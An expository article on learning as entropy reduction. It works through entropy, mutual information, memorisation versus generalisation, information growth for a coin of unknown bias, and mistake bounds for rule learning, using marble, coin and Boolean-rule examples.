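# Learning as entropy reduction: measuring in bits what a learner gains from data

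## Entropy, mutual information and learning in bits

Information theory measures uncertainty and its removal. Claude Shannon (1948) set out its main ideas in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, which dealt with communication systems such as telegraphs and telephones. Its usual unit is the bit, the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely options. Statisticians, and later machine learning researchers, applied the same measures to learning. A learner starts out ignorant of the process that generates its data, and after receiving some data it ends in a state that correlates with that process. The state may be a belief, a hypothesis or the weights of a neural network (the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour). Mutual information measures the strength of this correlation in bits, so the same unit applies to a person guessing a coin's bias and a language model with billions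 of weights.

The source, θ, is the unknown distribution or rule that generates the data. The sample, S, is the set of n examples the learner receives, and W is the learner's state after training. W can hold information about the source and also about the particular sample it produced. Much of the confusion in this subject comes from conflating these two quantities.

### Entropy and code length

Ghahramani's *Information Theory* (2000) begins with a dinner guest who has lost his host's apartment number. The building has 4 floors with 8 apartments each, so the guest faces 32 equally likely choices, or log₂ 32 = 5 bits of uncertainty. A neighbour tells him that the host lives on the top floor. That leaves 8 choices, or 3 bits of uncertainty, so the neighbour has conveyed 2 bits.

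When the choices are not equally likely, the entropy of a random quantity X is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

with the sum running over all the values x that X can take. The term −log₂ p(x) is the surprise of a single outcome, 1 bit for an outcome of probability 1/2 and 3 bits for one of probability 1/8. Entropy is the average surprise.

An outcome's surprise is also about the number of bits an efficient code needs to record it. Shannon gives the example of a source that emits the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Writing A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111 takes an average of 1.75 binary digits per letter, which equals the entropy of the source, and no code can do better. In general, a code based on a probability model q can record an outcome x in about −log₂ q(x) bits, called the code length of x under the model. Machine-learning practitioners train models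 to minimize this quantity, which they call log loss.

A wrong model makes for a longer code. Suppose the telegraphist believes that the four letters are equally common and spends 2 digits on each. The waste is 0.25 bits per letter, and its general formula is the relative entropy (also the Kullback–Leibler divergence) of the true distribution p from the assumed one q:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)].

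Relative entropy is zero only when q equals p. In his 1948 paper, Shannon used the term for a different quantity, the ratio of a source's entropy to the largest entropy its alphabet allows, which is 7/8 for these four letters.

### A joint table worked by hand

Take two bags of marbles. The plain bag holds only red marbles, and the mixed bag holds red and blue in equal numbers. Someone picks a bag by tossing a fair coin, keeps the choice secret and draws one marble. The bag is the source θ, the colour of the marble is the sample S, and the combinations have these probabilities:

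| | Red | Blue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bag | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Mixed bag | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Total | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1 |

The right-hand column gives the entropy of the bag, H(θ) = 1 bit. The bottom row gives the entropy of the colour, H(S) = 3/4 × 0.415 + 1/4 × 2 = 0.811 bits. Applying the same formula to the cells inside the table gives the joint entropy, H(θ,S) = 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 2 = 1.5 bits. The joint entropy is less than 1 + 0.811 = 1.811 bits because bag and colour are related.

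Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty that remains about one quantity after another becomes known. A blue marble leaves no uncertainty about the bag, because only the mixed bag contains blue marbles. A red marble makes the plain bag twice as likely as the mixed one, so the probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3 and the entropy is 0.918 bits. Red has probability 3/4, so H(θ|S) = 3/4 × 0.918 = 0.689 bits. If the bag is known instead, the colour is certain for the plain bag and has 1 bit of entropy for the mixed one. The bags are equally likely at the start, so H(S|θ) = 0.5 bits.

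Mutual information is the average drop in one entropy when the other quantity becomes known:

I(θ;S) = H(θ) − H(θ|S) = 1 − 0.689 = 0.311 bits.

Calculating from the colour instead, H(S) − H(S|θ) = 0.811 − 0.5, gives the same 0.311 bits. The two calculations always agree, so the marble's colour carries exactly as much information about the bag as the bag does about the colour. Mutual information is also a relative entropy, the average number of extra bits per draw used by a code that treats bag and colour as independent. It is therefore never negative, and it is zero only when the two are independent.

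The figure of 0.311 bits is an average. A blue marble settles the question and lowers the entropy by the full bit, while a red one lowers it by only 0.082 bits.

### From source to sample to state

The source produces the sample, and the learner computes its state from the sample, perhaps with some randomness of its own:

θ → S → W.

The arrows carry an assumption, that for anyone who already has the sample, the state offers nothing further about the source. The data-processing inequality follows from it. By the chain rule, the information that a pair of quantities carries is the information in one of them plus whatever the other adds. The information that S and W together carry about θ therefore has two expansions,

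I(θ;S) + I(θ;W|S) = I(θ;W) + I(θ;S|W).

Under the assumption, I(θ;W|S) is zero, and I(θ;S|W) cannot be negative, so I(W;θ) ≤ I(S;θ). The state W cannot hold more information about the source θ than the sample S did, whatever the learner does with the sample. The assumption fails if information about the source reaches the state other than through the sample, for instance if an engineer tuned the learner on earlier data from the same source. Counting the earlier data as part of S fixes this.

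*TherML* (2018), which applies ideas from thermodynamics to machine learning, adds that the information independent draws give about their source is at most the sum of what each would give alone. If the person draws a marble, puts it back and draws again, the two marbles carry 0.549 bits about the bag. That is less than twice the 0.311 bits from one marble, because the second marble's information partly repeats the first's.

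A learner can discard much of the sample without losing any information about the source. For example, it can record only whether any marble was blue, because one blue marble proves the bag is mixed, and the order and number of blue marbles add nothing to the proof. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. In *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction*, Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010) state the general rule that a summary preserves all the sample's information about the parameter if and only if it is sufficient.

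### Splitting the information about the sample

The chain rule yields one more identity. This time the question is how much information the state W carries about the source and the sample together, and again there are two expansions:

I(W;S) + I(W;θ|S) = I(W;θ) + I(W;S|θ).

The term I(W;θ|S) is zero as before. What remains is

I(W;S) = I(W;θ) + I(W;S|θ).

The information a learner's state holds about its sample splits into information about the source and information about details specific to that sample. Those details are whatever someone who knew the source perfectly would still be uncertain about. In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) explain the second part, I(W;S|θ), using an observer who knows the full data distribution but has not seen the data. I(W;S|θ) is how much the observer's uncertainty about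 the data drops after examining the trained model.

Here is the split for four learners who each see two marbles:

| What the learner keeps | I(W;S) | I(W;θ), about the bag | I(W;S\|θ), accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both colours, in order | 1.549 | 0.549 | 1.000 |
| Whether any marble was blue | 0.954 | 0.549 | 0.406 |
| The last colour only | 0.811 | 0.311 | 0.500 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The 0.001 discrepancy in the second row is due to rounding.) A learner who remembers only the last colour holds fewer bits about the sample than one who asks whether any blue was drawn, but more of those bits are accidental. Asking about blue still yields 0.406 accidental bits, because the mixed bag sometimes gives two reds and sometimes doesn't, and the answer depends on which happened.

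Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, use the same split for language models. They call the part specific to the training sample "unintended memorization" and the rest "generalization". For example, a model trained on a question that asks for 2¹⁰⁰ and gives the 31-digit answer may later produce those digits. It may have stored them, which is unintended memorization, or it may have learned to multiply, which is generalization. Entropies are averages over all the samples and models that could have arisen, but an engineer has only one dataset and one trained model. They therefore measure code lengths on the actual data and compare the trained model with a larger reference model that stands in for the source.

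### Why learning needs information and generalisation theory wants little of it

Two common claims about learning seem to contradict each other. The first is that learning means acquiring mutual information, so a good learner should have a lot of it. The second comes from generalisation theory, which studies the gap between a learner's expected loss on new data and its loss on the training sample. Theorems there bound this gap by a quantity that grows with mutual information, so learners with little of it have better guarantees.

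The statements concern different quantities. Learning requires I(W;θ), the information the learner's state holds about the source, while the theorems restrict I(W;S), the information it holds about the sample. The theorems apply to one fixed source, so every bit the state holds about the sample is about the sample's chance features. A low I(W;S) in that setting is compatible with any amount of knowledge about the source, but does not guarantee any. For example, a learner that keeps nothing from the sample has a generalisation gap of zero but has learned nothing.

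The two quantities differ more for longer samples. After ten marbles, a learner who keeps the whole sequence holds 5.994 bits about the sample, of which 0.994 concern the bag and 5 concern chance details of the draw. A learner who keeps only the answer about blue holds 1.000 bits, of which 0.994 concern the bag. Both predict the next ten marbles equally well, needing about 5 bits of code length on average. But the first learner needs zero bits to encode the ten marbles already drawn, because it has stored their sequence. The resulting gap of half a bit per marble between old and new marbles comes entirely from the chance details it stored.

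Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, put the point in general form. Learning the source takes at most H(θ) bits, a constant, while overfitting takes a number of bits that grows in proportion to the number of examples. They also show why training pushes a network towards the accidents. They split the expected log loss on the training labels into four terms:

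- the noise in the labels that would remain even for someone who knew the source
- the information about the source that the labels contain and the weights have missed
- the inefficiency of the network's predictions, given what its weights contain
- minus the information about the labels that the weights hold beyond what the source explains.

Only the last term is negative. Training can therefore lower the loss either by learning the source or by memorising, and the loss alone does not show which has happened.

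Achille and Soatto tested the account on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs. Randomly assigned labels follow no rule, and the information a network needed to fit them grew linearly with the number of examples. With the real labels, the information sufficient to fit the data without overfitting levelled off. When they penalised information in the weights, the network trained on random labels switched abruptly from fitting them to failing, close to the predicted transition. Their measure of information is a computable upper bound that contains an arbitrary constant, so the experiment is better evidence for how the information grows than for its size in bits. The claim that learning takes a constant number of bits also requires the source to have finite entropy. If the source has a continuous parameter, such as a coin whose bias may be any number between 0 and 1, the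 information about it keeps growing without limit, though slowly.

Brown and colleagues prove that accurate learning sometimes requires storing accidental details of the sample. In one of their tasks, the data fall into many clusters, and the learner must name the cluster of a new example. Each cluster fixes some of an example's d yes-or-no features and leaves the others random. When the sample contains just one example of a cluster, the learner cannot tell which features are fixed, so it has to keep most of both kinds to be accurate. In such tasks, any learner with near-optimal accuracy must store a constant fraction of all the bits in its sample, even though most are irrelevant to the labels. The requirement fades as data accumulate, because repeated examples from a cluster reveal which features vary. Some of the accidental bits a learner holds are therefore avoidable, but others are needed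 because it cannot yet tell what matters, especially for rare cases.

### Source information needs a prior

Every value of I(W;θ) so far depends on the coin toss that chose the bag, because the toss set the prior, the probabilities of the possible sources before any data arrive. If the plain bag had a prior probability of 0.9 instead of 0.5, a single marble would carry 0.186 bits about the bag instead of 0.311, even though the bags and marbles would be the same. If the person always took the mixed bag, H(θ) would be zero and no learner could gain any information about the source, although each marble would still carry one bit of randomness.

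This matters because there is usually only one real source. English text has one distribution, so we cannot say how many bits a language model has learned about English until we specify what else English might have been. Many analyses avoid the problem by holding the source fixed. *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (2026), a study of models that generate images and similar data by removing noise step by step, assumes one true source and describes memorisation as an extremely strong dependence of the trained model on its specific dataset. With a fixed source, I(W;θ) is zero by construction, and I(W;S) measures only information about accidents of the particular dataset.

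The accidental term can depend on the prior too. Brown and colleagues stress that their result would not hold if the learner knew the exact distribution, because the learner could then ignore the data, write down the best classifier, and store no bits about the sample. Their definition therefore averages over a range of possible distributions. *Bayesian Perspective on Memorization and Reconstruction* (2025) adopts the same form and describes the quantity as the information in a model that is "unique to the dataset".

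Entropy depends on what a person believes. In Ghahramani's example, a layman may have high entropy about tomorrow's weather while a meteorologist has low entropy. A confident belief can also be false, so someone who is sure from the outset that the bag is plain has zero entropy about it but is wrong half the time. A drop in a learner's entropy therefore counts as learning only to the extent that the prior was reasonable. Calculations of mutual information assume that the prior describes how sources really arise.

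### From Shannon's channel to Lindley's experiment

Shannon was studying channels that corrupt messages, not learners. In his example, a channel sends 1,000 binary symbols per second and noise flips 1 in 100. The channel transmits 919 bits per second, not the 990 left after subtracting the ten errors, because the receiver does not know which symbols are wrong. The correct amount to subtract is the conditional entropy of what was sent given what arrived, which is 0.081 bits per symbol. To show why counting correct symbols is misleading, Shannon also considered noise so heavy that the output is independent of the input. Half the symbols still arrive correctly by chance, but the channel transmits no information. Later writers named his formula for the rate, H(x) − H_y(x), mutual information. He also observed that entropy has the same form as a quantity in statistical mechanics, which becomes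 important when the learner's memory is a physical object.

Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, applied mutual information to statistics. Ebrahimi and colleagues describe the unknown parameter as taking the place of the transmitted signal, and the sample as taking the place of the noisy channel. The information an experiment provides is the expected drop in entropy about the parameter, I(S;θ), under a prior that the experimenter states beforehand. Lindley intended the measure for experiments that aim to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision, and he applied it to experimental design, where it helps to choose which question to ask.

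Ebrahimi and colleagues note that a particular observation can raise or lower entropy, but the average over possible observations can never rise. Suppose one bag is nine-tenths red, another is nine-tenths blue, and there is a 90% chance that the bag on the table is the red one. Drawing a blue marble from it makes the two bags equally likely, so the entropy rises from 0.469 bits to 1. The experimenter is now less certain, although the earlier certainty was misplaced if the bag is in fact the blue one. Averaged over both colours, the entropy still falls by 0.211 bits.

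Ebrahimi and colleagues also compare information about the parameter with information about the next observation. When observations are independent given the parameter, the sample contains no more information about the next observation than about the parameter, and often far less. With the original two bags, the first marble carries 0.311 bits about the bag but only 0.074 bits about the colour of the second marble. Most of what a learner finds out about a source is useful only over many predictions.

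Some statisticians objected to Lindley's reliance on a prior because they did not accept probabilities for hypotheses. *The theory of Information and statistical inference. I* (2016), a 1960s paper that its publisher put online in 2016, reports Lindley's opinion that Bayesian ideas would seem to be necessary to any theory of the information in an experiment, and tries to build such a theory without them. Lindley himself used his measure to rank certain pairs of experiments without reference to a prior. For example, drawing two marbles is at least as informative as drawing one, whatever anyone believes about the bags.

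## A coin of unknown bias: how information grows with sample size

The marble example had two possible sources, but a coin has infinitely many, because its bias θ, the probability of heads, can be any number between 0 and 1. Suppose a learner starts with a uniform prior, which spreads belief evenly over that range, and then watches n flips, whose recorded results are the sample S. The learner's state W is the posterior, which is the prior reweighted by how probable each bias makes S. The learner can compute it from the numbers of heads and tails alone, since their order carries no information about the bias.

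Specifying an arbitrary bias exactly takes infinitely many bits, so H(θ) is infinite. Differential entropy extends entropy to continuous quantities by replacing the sum with an integral, but Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning*, point out that it can be negative and that it changes with the units of measurement. The drop in differential entropy has neither problem and equals I(θ;S). The learner therefore gains a finite number of bits, even though the remaining uncertainty is still infinite.

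### From one flip to ten thousand

The information that the record of flips S gives about the bias θ is easiest to compute as I(θ;S) = H(S) − H(S|θ). For a single flip, heads and tails are equally likely beforehand, so H(S) is 1 bit. If the bias is known, the remaining entropy is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a two-headed one, and its average over all biases is 1/(2 ln 2) ≈ 0.721 bits. The first flip therefore gives 0.279 bits of information about the bias.

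For n flips the known-bias term is 0.721n. Under a uniform prior every number of heads from 0 to n is equally likely, so a record with h heads has probability 1/[(n+1)·C(n,h)], where C(n,h) is the number of orders in which h heads can occur. Averaging the surprise of these records gives H(S).

| Flips | Entropy of the record (bits) | About the coin | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
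| 10 | 8.45 | 1.23 | 7.21 |
| 100 | 74.88 | 2.74 | 72.13 |
| 1,000 | 725.73 | 4.38 | 721.35 |
| 10,000 | 7,219.52 | 6.04 | 7,213.48 |

After 100 flips, less than 4% of the entropy in the record of flips is information about the coin's bias, and after 10,000 flips, less than 0.1%. A learner who keeps only the number of heads discards most of the rest. For 100 flips, that number has log₂ 101 = 6.66 bits of entropy, of which 2.74 are information about the bias and 3.92 come from chance variation in the sample.

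Going from 100 flips to 200 adds 0.49 bits, and going from 200 to 400 adds another 0.49. The width of the posterior explains this. Its standard deviation is 0.045 after 70 heads in 100 flips and 0.023 after 280 heads in 400. Quadrupling the data halves the range of plausible biases, which adds one bit, so doubling the data adds about half a bit. Jeon and Van Roy make a similar argument with the rate-distortion function, the least information about the source that suffices for predictions within a stated tolerance. The data determine the bias to within about 1/√n, and specifying a number to that precision takes about log₂ √n = ½ log₂ n bits.

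With k adjustable parameters instead of one, the same thing happens to each of them:

I(θ;S) ≈ (k/2) log₂ n + c,

where c depends on the prior and the model but not on n. For the coin c is −0.60. A six-sided die has five free probabilities, so each doubling of the data adds 2.5 bits. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2001), in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, credit the general proof to Rissanen (1984) and to Clarke and Barron (1990).

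*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) gives the conditions for this law in a model in which documents draw their words from topics. Different parameter settings must produce different data, apart from a relabelling of the topics. The probabilities must vary smoothly, every small change in the parameters must have a detectable effect, and the prior must have a positive, continuous density. In that model n counts documents rather than words, because the words of one document are not independent draws. *Bayesian Effective Dimension from Information Growth* (2025) instead derives a model's effective number of parameters from the rate at which its information grows.

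The constant c can be large. Jeon and Van Roy analyse linear regression, where the output is a weighted sum of k inputs plus noise of variance σ². When there are many more examples than weights, the information is about (k/2) log₂[n/(σ²k)], so it depends on the number of examples per weight. With 1,000 weights, a million examples and a noise variance of 1, this is about 5,000 bits, half of what (k/2) log₂ n alone gives.

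The ½ log₂ n law may also take a very long time to set in. Bialek and colleagues describe a density proportional to exp(−sin αx) for x between 0 and 2π, with one unknown, α. If the prior allows very large values of α, the curve can oscillate so fast that some wrong α puts its peaks on almost every point observed so far. More data do not help until they rule out all such values, and then the estimate moves quickly to the right one, a change Bialek and colleagues compare to an "aha!" moment. The law does eventually hold, but no single sample size guarantees this for every prior.

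### The price of information in prediction errors

Half a bit per doubling matters because it determines how well the learner can predict. Under a uniform prior, a learner who has seen h heads in n flips gives the next head a probability of (h+1)/(n+2). Suppose the coin lands heads, heads, tails, heads. The learner gave these outcomes probabilities 1/2, 2/3, 1/4 and 3/5, whose product is 1/20. The uniform prior gave the whole record the same probability before any flips, 1/(5·4). The two always match because each prediction is a conditional probability, and multiplying them gives the probability of the whole record. The learner's total code length for a record S is therefore −log₂ m(S), where m(S) is the average of p(S|θ) over the prior. Here it is 4.32 bits. Someone who knew that the bias was 3/4 would have needed 3.25 bits, so not knowing the bias added 1.08 bits.

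In general the cost of not knowing the source is

log₂ [p(S|θ) / m(S)].

On average over coins drawn from the prior and records drawn from each coin, the learner's total log loss exceeds that of someone who knows the coin's bias by exactly I(θ;S), for every n. This average excess is the relative-entropy form of mutual information. Over 100 flips, it is 2.74 bits. Excess description length measures a similar total for neural networks.

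Jeon and Van Roy prove the identity without assuming independent examples. They interpret it to mean that a learner can gain a nat of information (1.44 bits, the unit that goes with natural logarithms) only by losing a nat on predictions that needed it. An optimal learner loses exactly one nat for each nat it gains. Any other predictor loses more, and the difference is the relative entropy of the optimal predictions from its own, summed over the examples. *Asymptotics of Continuous Bayes for Non-i.i.d. Sources* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2014) extends Clarke and Barron's analysis of the total to sources whose outputs depend on one another and whose behaviour changes over time.

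The excess loss on an example is the information that example adds. It is 0.279 bits on the first flip, 0.197 on the second and 0.007 on the 101st. Differentiating the half-log law gives k/(2n) nats per example, or 0.72k/n bits. Coming within 0.01 bits of the best possible prediction therefore takes about 72 flips of a coin, or about 72,000 examples for a model with 1,000 parameters.

Some learners beat this rate on particular sources. A learner who puts half the prior on an exactly fair coin loses at most 1 bit in total when the coin is fair, however many times it is flipped. Barron and Hengartner (1998) show in *Information theory and superefficiency* that efficient estimators have an expected loss of k/(2n), and that no estimator does better except on a set of parameter values with zero volume. Their proof relies on Rissanen's result that (k/2) log n is a lower bound for codes, again except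 on a set of zero volume.

*From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) stresses that the equality holds only for log loss. A gambler who wants to call the more likely side needs to know only whether the bias is above or below 1/2, and further bits about the coin do not improve the calls. The paper also separates the information in an update from what a real learner does with it. Prediction improves on average only if the new information outweighs any increase in the learner's inefficiency, so a learner that fits new examples badly, or makes its predictions worse elsewhere, can lose the benefit.

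### The worst-case prior

The 2.74 bits is an average over coins. With the same uniform prior, the learner's expected total log loss over 100 flips exceeds that of someone who knows the bias by about 2.3 bits if the coin is fair and by log₂ 101 = 6.66 bits if it has two heads. Someone who distrusts priors may prefer a guarantee that covers every coin.

The redundancy-capacity theorem gives the best such guarantee. Coding theorists call the extra code length redundancy, and a channel's capacity is the most information it can carry under any distribution of inputs. If the coin is the input and the record of flips is the output, the smallest total redundancy that a learner can guarantee for every coin equals the capacity, which is the largest I(θ;S) that any prior over coins produces.

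A single flip shows why. A learner who predicts heads with probability 1/2 loses 1 bit on a two-headed coin and 1 bit on a two-tailed one. Any other prediction loses more than 1 bit on one of them, so 1 bit is the smallest worst-case loss. The worst prior for the learner puts half its weight on each of these coins, and under it one flip reveals which coin it is and so carries exactly 1 bit. In general, an opponent could pick the coin at random from any prior. A learner who knows that prior does best by using it to predict, and the expected loss is then the mutual information between the coin and the flips. By the minimax theorem of game theory, if both play their best, the expected loss is the same whichever of them commits first.

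According to *Leave-One-Out Learning with Log-Loss* (2025), Harold Jeffreys's prior attains this guarantee for long records and smooth families. For a coin, its density is proportional to 1/√(θ(1−θ)), which puts extra weight near 0 and 1. For most coins, predicting 100 flips with this prior takes about 2.9 bits more than it would if the bias were known, and for a two-headed coin it takes 4.1 bits more. The leading term is still ½ log₂ n, so using the Jeffreys prior changes only the constant. The law does not hold for a two-headed coin under the uniform prior, where the number of extra bits grows as log₂ n, twice as fast. Clarke and Barron's formula covers only parameter values in the interior of the range, as *Asymptotic Redundancies for Universal Quantum Coding* notes.

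The worst-case loss is never lower than the average loss under a prior, and Jeon and Van Roy argue that it can be far higher for complicated models. They think a simple prior over neural networks gives useful predictions of how many examples a learner needs, while worst-case guarantees over a crude set of all possible networks are too weak to be useful.

### Predictive information

Bialek and colleagues measure learning without mentioning parameters. Their predictive information is the mutual information between the past of a data stream and its future,

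H(past) + H(future) − H(past and future together).

Any part of the entropy that grows in proportion to length cancels out of this expression, so predictive information depends only on the part that grows more slowly. In the coin's table, the column of chance bits cancels, leaving the column of bits about the coin. The first flip carries 0.08 bits about the second, 0.22 bits about the next ten, and 0.28 bits about an endless future, which would reveal the bias exactly. Predictive information grows at a rate equal to the excess loss per example, and the share of the record that helps prediction shrinks towards zero as the record gets longer.

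Three simulated chains of a billion spins, elements that point up or down and influence each other, illustrate this. In the first chain, the strength of the influence between neighbours stayed fixed. In the second, the simulation drew a new strength every 400,000 spins. The third also had changing strengths, but distant spins influenced each other too. Entropy plotted against length gave nearly straight lines for all three. Subtracting the linear part left a remainder that was constant for the first chain, logarithmic in the length for the second, and a power of the length for the third.

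A constant remainder means there is little to learn. For example, an observer who knows the phase of a periodic signal can predict everything. The remainder grows logarithmically when a fixed number of parameters governs the data, as with the coin. It grows as a power law when more data keep revealing more detail, as with a smooth but otherwise unknown density on an interval of length L. With n points the learner can in effect divide the interval into a number of bins proportional to √n, and the predictive information is about 0.72·√(nL/ℓ) bits, where ℓ sets how smooth the density is. When L equals ℓ, 10,000 points carry about 72 bits, compared with 6 for the coin. The excess loss per example falls as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times the data, whereas a coin needs twice as much.

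If a learner uses a histogram with n^ν bins, summing the contribution of each example gives information that grows as n^ν. Applying the half-log law to every bin would overestimate this as n^ν log n. Bialek and colleagues point out that the bins added late have had less data to inform them.

Text may belong to the power-law class. Wolfgang Hilberg conjectured in 1990 that the entropy of a text grows as a power of its length, with each further word adding less and less entropy, toward zero. *L²M* (2025) distinguishes this from a relaxed version, in which each further word still adds a steady amount of entropy and only the information shared between the two halves of a text grows as a power of its length. According to *Information Theory of Random Composition Trees* (2026), the relaxed version came from a reanalysis of Shannon's estimates for printed English. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling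 through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) connects it with the finding that language models improve as a power of their scale, which is what a source of this kind would produce. The measurements do not settle the question. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) finds that, at the lengths researchers can test, higher-order entropy measures fit a power of the logarithm of length, which grows more slowly than any power of length.

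### When the prior is wrong or omits the source

All the averages so far assume that coins really come from the learner's prior. Suppose instead that the biases are uniformly distributed but the learner expects nearly fair coins, as if it had already seen nine heads and nine tails. *Information, Estimation, and Prediction for Discrete Memoryless Channels via Poissonization* (2026) proves that the total extra loss from a wrong prior equals the relative entropy between the true and assumed distributions of the data. Jeon and Van Roy bound this loss by the relative entropy between the two priors. In this example the bound is 6.2 bits for any number of flips, so the average extra loss per flip approaches zero as the number of flips grows.

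If the list of possible sources is finite, a learner who gave the true source a prior probability of 1/1,000 ends up at most log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits behind someone who knew the source.

That bound becomes infinite when the prior gives the true source zero probability. Suppose a learner is convinced that the bias is either 0.5 or 0.9, but it is really 0.7. Each flip favours 0.5 by 0.10 bits on average, because 0.5 predicts the data better than 0.9 does, and after 100 flips the odds for 0.5 are typically more than a thousand to one. The learner's uncertainty has fallen from 1 bit almost to zero, but its belief is false. It loses 0.12 bits on every later flip, or about 119 bits over 1,000 flips, whereas the learner with the uniform prior loses about 4.1 bits in total over the same flips. Shalizi (2009) gives conditions under which Bayesian updating still converges when every hypothesis is wrong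 and the data have complicated dependencies.

Jeon and Van Roy bound the loss in such cases by two terms, one that shrinks as data accumulate and one that does not. In their linear regression, a learner that ignores one of the k inputs loses about 1/(2kσ²) nats per example, no matter how many examples it sees.

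## A hidden rule found by elimination

Unlike coin flips, the labels in this case involve no chance. The source θ is a fixed rule that labels every input 0 or 1 without error, and the learner has a finite list of candidate rules. Each labelled example removes every rule that disagrees with it. The learner's state W is the list of surviving rules, with their prior probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. Anyone who knew the rule could predict every label, so all the entropy of the labels is information about the source. The learner can gain at most as many bits as it was initially uncertain about. For a list of 1,024 equally likely rules, that is log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, and a learner who has gained all 10 has identified the rule.

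### Four rules and two inputs

Chernowitz (2026), in *Leveraged Learning*, begins with rules that turn one bit into one bit. There are only four:

| Rule | Label of input 0 | Label of input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy | 0 | 1 |
| Flip | 1 | 0 |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 |

He measures predictive uncertainty by adding up the separate entropies of each input's label. If the four rules are equally likely, each label is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the total is 2 bits. Suppose the learner finds out that input 0 has label 1. That label had probability 1/2, so its surprise is 1 bit. It eliminates Always 0 and Copy. Flip and Always 1 remain, and they disagree about input 1, so that label is as uncertain as before. Predictive uncertainty has fallen from 2 bits to 1, a drop equal to the surprise.

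Now suppose the learner knows beforehand that the rule is not constant, which leaves Copy and Flip. Each label taken alone is still a coin toss, so the predictive uncertainty summed over the two inputs is still 2 bits. Learning that input 0 has label 1 leaves only Flip, which also determines the label of input 1, so this one bit of information removes both bits of predictive uncertainty.

Chernowitz calls this ratio leverage:

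leverage = expected predictive uncertainty cleared / expected surprise received.

The leverage of the first label varies smoothly between the two cases. If the two constant rules together have probability c, the leverage is 2 − h(c), where h(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p. When c is 0.1, the leverage is 1.53.

The label supplies only one of the two bits. With only Copy and Flip on the list, the uncertainty about the rule is 1 bit, and the label removes all of it. The sum of 2 bits counts this uncertainty twice, because the two labels always differ, which the learner already knew from its prior. Chernowitz measures such knowledge as the sum of the labels' entropies minus their joint entropy, here 2 − 1 = 1 bit, and shows that any expected leverage above 1 depends on it.

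A wrong prior can mislead a learner about inputs it hasn't seen. If the true rule is Always 1 but the learner has excluded the constant rules, a single label makes it certain of the wrong answer for the other input.

Leverage is also a ratio of averages, so a single run can fall below it. In Chernowitz's larger example, with 16 rules and an uneven prior, the best opening question is expected to clear 1.104 bits on average for 0.979 bits received. In the run he describes, the answer was the less likely label, and the learner received 1.269 bits but cleared only 0.748.

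### A prior that treats all rules alike

With ten input bits there are 1,024 inputs and 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules. Suppose a learner gives every rule the same prior probability. For any unseen input, each rule that fits the data so far can be paired with another that differs only on that input. The two are equally probable, so the learner's prediction is always 50:50, even when only one label is missing and two rules remain. Its leverage is 1 throughout, and it must receive all 1,024 labels to identify the rule.

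Randomly assigned labels, like those in Achille and Soatto's experiment, put any learner in this position, because every rule really is equally likely.

Other priors have the same defect. Chernowitz shows that leverage is 1 whenever the prior treats the labels as independent. For example, a learner who independently gives each label a 0.9 probability of being 1 will predict unseen labels well if that probability is right, but the labels it sees will never improve its predictions of the others. At the other extreme, a learner who is sure that the rule is constant but does not know which constant learns every label from the first one, so its leverage equals the number of inputs.

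A preference for simple rules falls in between. Chernowitz found the fewest AND gates needed to compute each of the 65,536 rules with four input bits and one output bit, and made a rule less probable by a factor of e for each gate. This prior stores 2.48 bits of knowledge about how the labels relate. When he doubled the strength of the preference, it stored 8.10 bits, and the average leverage peaked at 2.20 after six of the 16 inputs. These gains depend on the true rule being drawn from the same distribution, so the preference helps only where true rules tend to be simple.

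### How many mistakes the learner makes

A learner who must commit to an answer cares about mistakes as well as uncertainty. Haussler, Kearns and Schapire (1994) connect the two in *Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning Using Information Theory*. Their learner sees an input, predicts its label by a weighted vote of the surviving rules, and is then told the correct label. If the surviving rules that give the label 1 have total probability p, it predicts 1 when p is above 1/2, predicts 0 when p is below 1/2, and tosses a coin in a tie.

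The chance of a mistake is then the smaller of p and 1−p, and the expected information in the label is h(p). The two obey

min(p, 1−p) ≤ h(p)/2.

As p goes from 0 to 1/2, the left side rises in a straight line from 0 to 1/2. The right side has the same endpoints but lies above the line between them, because the entropy curve bulges upward. Both sides are symmetric about p = 1/2, so the same holds for larger p. The chance of a wrong prediction is therefore at most half the number of bits expected from the label.

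Now add this up over all the examples. The left sides sum to the expected number of mistakes. The bits sum to the information that the labels carry about the rule, which cannot exceed the entropy of the prior. So

expected mistakes ≤ ½ H(θ).

With 1,024 equally likely rules, the learner makes at most five mistakes on average, whether it predicts a hundred labels or a billion. The inputs can come in any order that does not depend on the rule.

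Even with bad luck, the learner makes at most ten mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining probability and the true rule started with 1/1,024 of it. This limit holds even if some rules are in fact much more common than others. But the true rule must be on the list, and the learner must be able to search the list, which is a separate difficulty when there are 2¹⁰⁰ rules.

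Haussler and colleagues also study a learner that, instead of taking a vote, picks one surviving rule at random, in proportion to its probability, and uses its prediction. This learner's chance of a mistake is 2p(1−p), which is also at most h(p)/2, so the limit of five applies to it too.

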